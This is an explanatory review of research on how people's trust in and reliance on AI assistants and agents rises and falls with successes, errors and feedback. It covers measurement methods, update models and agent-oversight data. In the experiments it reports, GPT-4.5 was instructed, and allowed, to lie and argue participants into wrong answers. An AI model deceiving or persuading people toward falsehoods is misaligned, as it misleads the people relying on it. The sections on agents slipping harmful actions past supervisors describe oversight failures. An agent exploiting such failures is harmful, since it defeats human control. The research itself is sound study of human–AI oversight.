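# How human trust in an AI assistant changes over repeated use and errors

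## What trust in an assistant is and how its changes are measured

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks when someone asks it to in ordinary language. These assistants are often useful but sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers can look much like their right ones. Regular users therefore have to keep deciding how closely to check them. They usually base that decision partly on an impression from earlier uses, which new successes and failures can shift.

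Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and engineers studied "trust in automation" in people who supervised autopilots, factory controllers and other machines. Most of the vocabulary and many of the measures come from that work. Researchers have since applied them to language-model assistants and to agents, which are AI assistants that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. Misplaced trust can do more harm with an agent, because a command may cause damage before anyone reads the result.

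### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definition comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which drew on research about trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an assistant will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Someone who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if the assistant is wrong, does not need to trust it.

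Reliance is what a person does, such as following advice, accepting output or approving an action. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance the behaviour, and many other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

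Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand. For example, if an assistant translates menus well but rental contracts badly, a traveller with calibrated trust trusts it with menus and doubts it on contracts. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when an assistant's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% and its user trusts it only slightly more. Specificity is poor when a person holds one overall opinion of a system that is good at some functions and bad at others.

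Overreliance means accepting wrong output, as when an assistant converts a recipe to metric with twice the right amount of salt and the cook uses it. Underreliance means rejecting correct output. For example, an office worker might throw away a correct spreadsheet formula and spend the afternoon adding up the column by hand. Lee and See give a larger-scale example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

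Calibrated trust does not rule out overreliance. A user who correctly believes that an assistant is right 95% of the time may still accept every answer, including the wrong 5%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore treat appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act accordingly.

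When a person supervises an agent, the error that matters most is an oversight failure, in which the agent takes a harmful or unauthorised action that the supervisor could have stopped but did not. This is a kind of overreliance in which the person approves an action rather than accepts an answer.

### What a questionnaire at the end leaves out

Most studies of trust in automation have measured it once, after the last task. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this the snapshot view and illustrate its limits with two people whose trust is equal at one moment but changing differently. Two users might both finish a study at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, one having risen from 40 and the other having fallen from 85. The final questionnaire would record the same trust for both, but if the trends continue, the first user will soon check the assistant's work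 less and the second will check it more. The final score also doesn't show whether trust fell gradually or after a single bad answer.

Asking people about their trust more often would help, but this is harder with long questionnaires. The most widely used published questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, note that filling in 12 items interrupts the work and may influence it, so researchers typically use the scale only at the end of a task or block. They tested the scale and then cut it to three items for repeated use. In one of their studies, 270 people read a short account of an AI product that had served them well or badly. For an assistant that recommends phone plans, average trust was 5.03 out of 7 in the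 good version and 3.38 in the bad one, so the scale does reflect differences in performance. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, but the tests did not measure whether they actually did.

One of the 12 statements, "I am familiar with the system", causes a problem specific to research on repeated use, because agreement with it will tend to rise with practice whether or not trust does. A move from 1 to 7 on that item alone raises the average by half a point.

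Many researchers write their own questions to measure trust instead of using an established scale. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) catalogued 30 measures in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* and found that custom scales, often a single unvalidated question, were the most common. Comparing levels of trust between studies is therefore risky.

### Measures that follow people through a task

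The simplest way to see movement is a slider after every trial. Yang and colleagues had 75 people do 40 rounds of a memory test. In each round the participant picked which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's suggestion, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and then moved a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely". The quantity of interest is the change from one round to the next:

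trust adjustment in round *i* = trust after round *i* − trust after round *i* − 1

Forty rounds give 39 adjustments per person, and researchers can match each one to what the aid had just done. But few people normally rate their assistant every half minute, and being asked may make them think about trust more than they otherwise would. The scale is also bounded, so someone at 95 can rise by at most 5 points but fall by up to 95. This matters when researchers compare the effects of a success and a failure.

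Behavioural measures avoid the question. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's answer matches the assistant's. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because a person and an assistant who can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on their own will agree on at least 80 even if the person never looks at the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore pairs it with the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the assistant's answer. With 20 disagreements and 15 changes, the switch fraction is 0.75. To find out how many of those 15 changes were improvements, researchers have to split the cases by whether the advice was right.

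The switch fraction also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Everyday chatbot users mostly ask before they think, so the procedure may well make people more careful than they are in ordinary use.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight on advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give it as:

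weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a homeowner guesses that repainting a flat will cost €1,000, an assistant estimates €1,400, and the homeowner settles on €1,100. The homeowner moved €100 of the €400 towards the assistant's estimate, so the weight of advice is 100/400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn 0.25 into 4. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice as the only common measure of reliance that extends to answers on a continuous scale.

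The weight is unstable when the first guess is already close to the advice. Had the homeowner started at €1,390 and ended at €1,420, the weight would be 3, although the estimate barely changed. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns of this instability and of values below zero, which arise when someone moves away from the advice. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, points out. Those cases, where the person and the assistant agreed most, usually drop out of the data.

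Averages can also hide how people use advice. Studies of advice-taking typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, which could reflect cautious compromise, but Love and colleagues explain that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has the same average. These are very different users for anyone worried about missed errors, and only the full distribution of weights distinguishes them.

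Having people bet money on their judgements can make their answers more sincere. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had invented premises, so participants could not look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. The researchers treat the size of the bet as a proxy for trust. The proxy is imperfect because participants bet on their own judgement, so someone who is certain the system is wrong should also bet 10 cents. People who like gambling will also bet more on every question.

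### Usage logs and eye movements

Outside the laboratory, companies that run agents have records of what customers did over months. By default, many agents have shown a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Users can often switch to auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that both became more common as users gained experience. If auto-approval is a sign of trust and interruption a sign of distrust, these two trends conflict. Anthropic interprets them as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the logs record only users' actions, not their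 attitudes. New users started with manual approval, so some of the change may be people adjusting the setting to suit their preferences. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. The customer base was growing fast too, and the data come from one product used mainly for programming.

Users can also approve an action without checking it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so careful reviewers would also approve a high proportion of them. Separating care from habit requires knowing which actions were bad, so in a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. This is the closest measure here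 to a direct count of oversight failures, although the command never ran and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user, so a missing approval in later logs may be weak evidence about the person's trust.

Eye tracking uses a camera to record how often and how long a person looks at the information they would need to verify the machine's work. Researchers usually take fewer looks as a sign of more trust. The method measures continuously, without asking the person questions. However, it usually needs special hardware, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes, and looking at a line of code does not prove that the person read it. Researchers also classify it differently. Kohn and colleagues list gaze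 with heart rate and skin response as a physiological measure, while *Trust in automated vehicles* lists it as a behavioural one.

### When stated trust and behaviour diverge

The choice of measure matters because people do not always rely on assistants as much as they say they trust them. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. Love and colleagues describe two studies in which people's views of an aid and their use of it clearly diverged. In an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. Schmitt and colleagues studied people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and found such large differences between stated trust and behaviour that they coined the term "trust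 reliance paradox".

People may rely on an assistant without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A programmer with a deadline may accept code they doubt, and a student may trust an assistant completely but still do the exercise alone to learn. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that the same decision to rely can come from high trust in one person and low trust in another, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish high trust from low.

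One experiment can find that trust ratings on a slider drop sharply after an error, while another finds that people switch to the assistant's advice about as often as before. These results are compatible, because people may think less of the assistant but keep using it for lack of anything better. Behavioural studies can also differ in how they define overreliance. If a person starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review follow an approach that counts this as overreliance. Another ten follow an approach that excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. Behaviour is a better guide than stated trust to who misses an agent's harmful action, and a fall in stated trust is weak evidence that anyone has started checking more.

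### Three time scales

Trust can change between trials, between sessions, and over months of use. Researchers use different kinds of study for each timescale.

Researchers use single-sitting experiments, such as the slider and betting studies, to measure how trust changes from trial to trial. They control every error, so they can tie each change in trust to its cause. But the betting game took participants under seven minutes on average, which is too short to form a habit.

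Measuring how trust changes between sessions requires participants to return. An Eindhoven doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across its studies, the thesis finds that trust and reliance change differently over time. Multi-session studies can show whether an impression lasts after a few days away from the assistant, but they cost more than single-session studies and some participants drop out.

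Evidence about trust over months and years comes from usage logs and interviews, such as the same thesis's interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. These sources cover real users with real stakes, but researchers don't control the conditions. The assistant improves, the tasks change, and users who lost trust may have left before anyone counted them. People interviewed can also misremember. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on appropriate reliance mostly measure one-off interactions, so there is least controlled evidence about the longer period in which people settle into supervising an agent.

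## How one success or one failure changes trust

Trust usually rises a little when an assistant gets something right and falls more when it gets something wrong. Researchers have seen this pattern since the early 1990s, first with factory controllers and later with decision aids and AI advice. They are less sure why the fall is bigger. Recent work also suggests that most single events don't change people's stated opinion.

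### The pasteurisation experiment

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, setting each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

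Descriptions of the second fault differ. Yang and colleagues count two failures in 50 trials, but Dekarske, Kong and Joshi write in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for all trials on another. The abstract of Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), also mentions both transient and continuous faults. The fault on trial 26 was probably brief, and the one that began on trial 40 probably persisted. If so, only the first drop shows the effect of a single failure.

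Lee and Moray used the ratings to build a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from the values before it. Dekarske and colleagues give it as:

trust(*t*) = φ₁ × trust(*t* − 1) + A₁ × performance(*t*) + A₁φ₂ × performance(*t* − 1) + A₂ × fault(*t*) + A₂φ₃ × fault(*t* − 1) + a(*t*)

Here *t* is the trial number, performance is the plant's output, fault represents the pump fault, and a(*t*) is random variation. The researchers estimated the other symbols from the data. A fault goes on affecting trust after the pump is working again because the previous trial's trust is one of the inputs. Suppose φ₁ were 0.6 (an invented value) and a fault lowered trust by 3 points. Ignoring the model's other terms, trust would still be 1.8 points lower one trial later and about 1.1 points lower the trial after that. Lee's thesis reports that the effects of both types of fault were spread over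 several trials in this way.

The instructions may have made trust look more dependent on performance than it was. They asked people to assess "the plant's performance" on four criteria, including trust, and Dekarske and colleagues suspect this wording made the ratings follow output. The equation also gives a fault the same immediate effect on trust whether it comes after five good trials or five hundred.

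In a later experiment in the thesis, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, at least in this plant.

### Forty rounds with a fallible aid

Failures were rare in the early experiments, so their large effect on trust might have come from their novelty. In a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, for example, participants saw one or two failures among 20 successes. The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with more frequent errors. In it, 75 people moved a trust slider after each of 40 rounds. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so some people saw 12 wrong suggestions. The researchers told participants that the aid was imperfect but not how often it erred. Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so learning whether the final answer was correct also showed them whether the aid had been right.

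The researchers sorted the rounds by whether the person's first answer, the aid's advice and the person's final answer were right. Two of the eight combinations almost never occurred, because they required someone to abandon an answer that the aid had just agreed with. The other six gave these changes on the 100-point slider:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | People | Average change in trust | Standard deviation |
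|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 | 4.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 | 4.4 |

Correct advice raised trust by 1 to 2 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 4 to 5. This is negativity bias, the tendency of one failure to lower trust more than one success raises it. The bias also appeared in comparisons of rounds that differed only in the quality of the advice. When people were right both before and after the advice, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7. The novelty of errors can't fully explain this asymmetry, which persisted at error rates of up to 30%. But the standard deviations for wrong advice are about as large as the averages, so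 people varied a lot in how strongly they reacted to errors.

The three reliability levels did not differ significantly in how much a single success or failure changed trust, but average trust after the fortieth round was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to accumulated failures, since a less reliable aid fails more often and each failure lowers trust by a few points. People's trust had fairly good resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because a 20-point difference in reliability produced a 25-point difference in trust. However, they got immediate feedback on every round, which chatbot users rarely get.

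### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

The change in trust differs across the three rows for wrong advice, so people judge the aid by more than its advice. There are two proposed explanations for these differences.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two patients whom a clinical system wrongly rates as at low risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors remove the dangerous growths in time. The other skips it and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the second patient would probably lose more trust in it. In the experiment, after bad advice, people whose first answer was right lost 5.0 points of trust when they ended up wrong and 3.7 when they kept their correct answer, a significant difference. After good advice, trust rose by 1.9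 points when people ended up right and 1.6 when they ended up wrong, but this difference was not significant.

Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an error that does no harm, which they call disconcerting. It would mean that a supervisor learns less from a near miss than from an accident, even when the assistant performed equally badly in both. However, the comparison does not cleanly test outcome bias, because participants chose whether to follow the advice. Those who followed it may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose. An experiment that randomly assigned the outcome would separate the two explanations.

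The contrast effect is a shift in judgement caused by comparison with something nearby, as when an average job candidate looks better after two weak ones. Here, people compare the advice with their own answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer was wrong, but by only 1.2 when it was right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the person had been right and by 4.2 when they had also been wrong, but this difference could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.07).

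The better-supported half of the contrast effect could cause trouble outside the laboratory, because assistants would gain the most trust on tasks that people do badly themselves. People are often least able to spot an assistant's errors on those tasks.

### Trust as a running tally

Lee and Moray's equation treats each change as an addition or subtraction, and nothing in it keeps predicted trust within the scale. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that avoids both problems by keeping two totals. One, α (alpha), represents accumulated good experience, and the other, β (beta), represents accumulated bad experience. The person's starting values reflect the opinion they bring with them. The totals then change after each task:

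- after a success, α increases by *w*ˢ and β stays the same
- after a failure, β increases by *w*ᶠ and α stays the same

The weights *w*ˢ and *w*ᶠ are how much a success and a failure count for that person. The model treats trust after each task as a draw from a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on α and β. The prediction is the average of that distribution:

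expected trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts with α = 8 and β = 2. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β.

| Point in the sequence | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After 10 successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |
| After 27 more successes | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |

Ten successes raise trust by 0.10, to 0.90. One failure then more than cancels the gain, and it takes 27 further successes to get back to 0.90. If the same user sees 100 successes before the failure, α is 108 and trust is 0.98. The failure then lowers trust only to 108/113, or 0.96, but getting back to the earlier level would take 162 further successes, because α has to grow in proportion to β.

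Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three properties of trust that earlier experiments had found. The first is continuity, which means that trust now depends on trust a moment ago. The model has this property because each update starts from the existing totals. The other two are negativity bias and stabilisation, which means that trust tends to settle over repeated use of the same system.

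For negativity bias, the update rule gives the size of each change. Writing *D* for α + β:

rise after a success = *w*ˢβ / [*D*(*D* + *w*ˢ)]

fall after a failure = *w*ᶠα / [*D*(*D* + *w*ᶠ)]

At α = 18 and β = 2, with the weights from the example, a success adds 0.005 to trust and a failure removes 0.117 from it. The heavier weight on failures explains only part of that difference. If both weights were 1, a failure would still remove 0.043, nine times what a success adds, because someone who already expects an assistant to be right nine times in ten learns more from a wrong answer than from another right one.

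With equal weights, the ratio of fall to rise is α/β, so when a person's trust is at 0.75, a failure should lower it three times as much as a success raises it. The matched comparisons in Yang and colleagues' table have ratios of about 2.6 and 3.1, and average final trust in the three groups ranged from 57 to 82 points. If the slider works roughly like a probability, the asymmetry in that experiment is about what someone who weighs successes and failures equally would show. Trust did fall more after a failure than it rose after a success, but that is not enough to prove that people overreact to errors.

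The fitted weights are better evidence that a failure changes trust more than a success does. Guo and Yang estimated two starting values and two weights for each of 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones searching for threats over 100 trials. For most of them, the weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes.

Stabilisation follows from the growing totals, because each new event is a smaller share of *D*. For an assistant with constant reliability *r*, trust eventually settles at:

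*r* *w*ˢ / [*r* *w*ˢ + (1 − *r*) *w*ᶠ]

If the two weights are equal, this simplifies to *r*, and trust ends up perfectly calibrated. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a 90% reliable assistant settles at 0.75, and further use would not correct the bias. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, average final trust was lower than the aid's reliability in every group, as would be expected if failures weigh more than successes, though 40 rounds may have been too few for trust to settle.

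### How well the tally fits, and whom it fits

The model predicted the drone supervisors' trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Optimo, because Guo and Yang had to limit the rivals to the new model's inputs, which removed the information about people's behaviour that Optimo normally uses. The new model learned from each person's first 10 trust ratings and then received another rating every 10 trials. Its error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

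People's trust curves fell into three groups. In the largest, the "Bayesian decision makers", trust followed the drones' performance and gradually settled. The trust of "oscillators" rose and fell throughout. "Disbelievers" gave very low ratings throughout, however the drones performed. These labels describe patterns in one experiment and may not be lasting personality types. They are also partly circular, because one of the two measures used to sort people was how badly the model predicted them, so a "Bayesian decision maker" is to some extent just a person the model fits. Still, the average curve clearly describes some people badly, and a disbeliever's trust hardly responds to single successes.

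The model assumes that the user learns at once whether each task succeeded, so it does not account for errors the user misses. In practice, an unnoticed failure feels like a success and would add to α. If the user with weights of 1 and 3 noticed only half the errors of a 90% reliable assistant, trust would settle at 0.86 instead of 0.75.

The model also leaves out severity. A typo in an email and a deleted folder each count as one failure, although later experiments suggest that people treat them differently. The model doesn't include the outcome bias or the contrast effect either, since its only input is whether the system succeeded.

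It also assumes that the system never changes, which is untrue of AI assistants that companies update every few months. If an update made the assistant wrong half the time after the 100 successes in the example, five failures in the next ten tasks would still leave expected trust at 0.87. The old successes count in full, although they are now weak evidence about the updated assistant. To correct for this, several newer models include a term that gives older evidence less weight.

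### Newer models of trust in AI advice

Guo and Yang fitted weights to people's ratings, whereas *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared how far each person's opinion moved with how far it should have moved. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, where it was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. In each of 10 trials per task, people chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. These estimates measure belief about accuracy, which is narrower than trust, but they can be checked against a correct value.

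The benchmark also uses a Beta distribution, with equal weight on successes and failures. To find out how firmly people held their first opinion, the researchers asked beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The ideal change in belief after trial *t* is then:

(outcome − current benchmark belief) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n*₀ measures how firm the first opinion is. For example, if the belief starts at 70% and *n*₀ is 9, the benchmark raises the belief by 3 points after a right answer on the first trial and lowers it by 7 after a wrong one. On average, people changed their belief in the correct direction, but only by about half as much as the benchmark. This seems to conflict with the idea that people overreact to a single error.

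People's opinions of the AI also carried over from one task to the next, although its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. When someone's belief about the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A success at checking grammar therefore made people slightly more trusting of a travel plan. People who thought the AI was more accurate were also more likely to hand it the next question.

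*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that the average of half a step comes more from occasional large changes than from everyone moving a little each time. After 67.3% of the trials, people gave exactly the same estimate as before. When they did change it, they moved about 95% as far as the benchmark on average. That figure leaves out every trial without a change, so it does not show that people are nearly perfect learners. Some of the unchanged answers may come from rounding or boredom, because people can easily leave a slider where it is after a small change of mind.

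The bigger the gap between what people expected and what happened, the more likely they were to change their estimate. After allowing for that gap, they were slightly more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. This is modest support for a real negativity bias, although Biswas and colleagues note that people who already gave high estimates had little room to raise them. The researchers also looked for the model that best fitted each of 656 sequences of ten trials. Among the models that predict a whole sequence from the person's starting estimate and the AI's results, one in which the estimate never changes fitted best in 35.5% of cases, and one with different learning rates for good and bad news in 26.1%. These percentages are rough because ten trials is very little data. In simulations where the true model was known, the researchers' method correctly identified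 the no-change model only 60% of the time and the model with two learning rates 40% of the time.

Participants who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in 30 trials were off by about 30 percentage points on average by the end of a task, compared with 21 for everyone else. Their estimates therefore did not stay the same simply because they had been right from the start. Judging by their answers, seeing the AI make an error was not enough to correct these participants' wrong opinions.

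The strongest challenge to a fixed negativity bias comes from Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants saw an AI's stated confidence in each of 50 answers, judged whether the answer was right, and then found out. The researchers modelled baseline trust, meaning trust apart from the confidence shown on a given trial, with an error-driven rule from the psychology of learning:

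new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × (outcome − expected chance of success)

Li and Steyvers let the learning rate differ between right and wrong answers. When the AI was overconfident, the rate was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones, which looks like negativity bias. When the AI was underconfident, the order reversed, with 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. When its confidence was well calibrated, the two rates were more similar. Li and Steyvers interpret this as people learning most from whichever outcome is more informative. The results suggest that the extra weight on failures depends on the situation. However, the task took about nine minutes and a wrong judgement cost a participant one cent, so it can't show whether people would respond the same way to an error that hurt them.

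*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a deepfake-detection experiment in which expectations also mattered. In the model, people's willingness to agree with the AI changed with their trust in it, and that trust depended on how capable they expected it to be. The same mistake could therefore matter more to someone who had expected better.

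Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Lee and Moray's approach in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. They use one linear equation when performance is good and another when it is poor, and reduce the effect of performance as trust nears either end of the scale. This lets them estimate from the data whether a given person reacts more to failures than to successes, rather than assuming it. They fitted versions of the model to individuals, to clusters of similar people and to all 51 participants in a simulated search for survivors. They suggest that the cluster version could help a system monitor a supervisor's trust while asking few questions.

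The order of events may matter too. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. A time-series model predicted trust better in the group where the searcher's ability changed from round to round than in the group where it stayed constant for 21 rounds. The researchers suggest that people may give recent performance extra weight, which the simple tally of successes and failures does not account for.

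In nearly all of these experiments, people learned the result within seconds. One exception is *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations*, which follows 53 people through a visual search task over several weeks and predicts their trust mainly from different kinds of delayed feedback.

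## What users learn when nobody tells them which answers were wrong

A wrong answer lowers trust only if the user notices or suspects the error. Participants in most of the experiments described so far received ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the assistant that shows whether its answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may never get this feedback.

If missed errors count as successes in Guo and Yang's model, a given user's trust settles at a level that depends only on the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user notices. If an assistant is wrong 40% of the time and the user notices a quarter of its errors, they would end up trusting it as much as they would trust an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time if they noticed every error. This is only a calculation from the model, and real users may suspect errors that they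 can't confirm.

### Learning from feedback over five conversations

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and students got about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" and answered them again. In Experiment 1, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

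The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so it was right for about half of the participants.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often they adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with their own:

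| Assistant's record in conversations 1–4 | Conversation 1 | Conversation 4 | Conversation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

With feedback, people came to follow the good assistant more and the bad ones less. The figures for conversations 1 and 4 are rough because in any one conversation the assistant disagreed with only about half of each group, or about 20 people.

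The most striking number is the 61% who adopted the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times running. Part of the explanation is that the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Average initial confidence was 21% on those questions, compared with 91% on the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues estimated how often people would switch by chance as:

chance of switching = (1 − initial confidence) / 2

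This gives about 40% for the fifth conversation, so the assistant with the worst possible record still did clearly better than chance, but by about 20 points rather than 61.

### The same conversations without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, 90% adopted the assistant's answer when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong. Their willingness to follow the assistant also did not change systematically over the first four conversations.

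Because the researchers had run these two experiments at different times, they randomly assigned feedback in Experiment 3, which had 420 students and again used GPT-4.5. They also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the groups had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer for the assistant's wrong one:

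| Format | Feedback | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The assistant with the bad record led 48% to 38%, but that gap could easily have arisen by chance. With feedback, a good record helped both the conversational assistant and the hints. On the main measure, it did not help the conversational assistant significantly more. People may therefore have learned only that the source tends to be right, without building rapport with it. The conversational assistant was still more persuasive overall, at 42% compared with 17% for hints.

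The percentages in this table are rates of overreliance, so higher is worse. Feedback made people less likely to rely on the assistant that was always wrong, but more likely to accept a wrong answer from a previously reliable assistant (67%, compared with 38% without feedback). Their trust matched the assistant's record, but that record didn't help them on the one question it got wrong. A supervisor whose agent has worked well for weeks could be in a similar position when the agent first does something harmful.

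*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also found, in two experiments, that showing people the outcomes increased the weight they gave to an AI's predictions more reliably than making the model easier to interpret did.

It is less clear whether feedback also improves decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only 10 of the studies gave feedback on outcomes, and none varied it experimentally. People and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone when there was feedback, and 0.17 below when there was none. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest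 in other ways.

### Judging the assistant by one's own answers

People without feedback can still judge answers using their own knowledge. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation, they followed the assistant with the bad record just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

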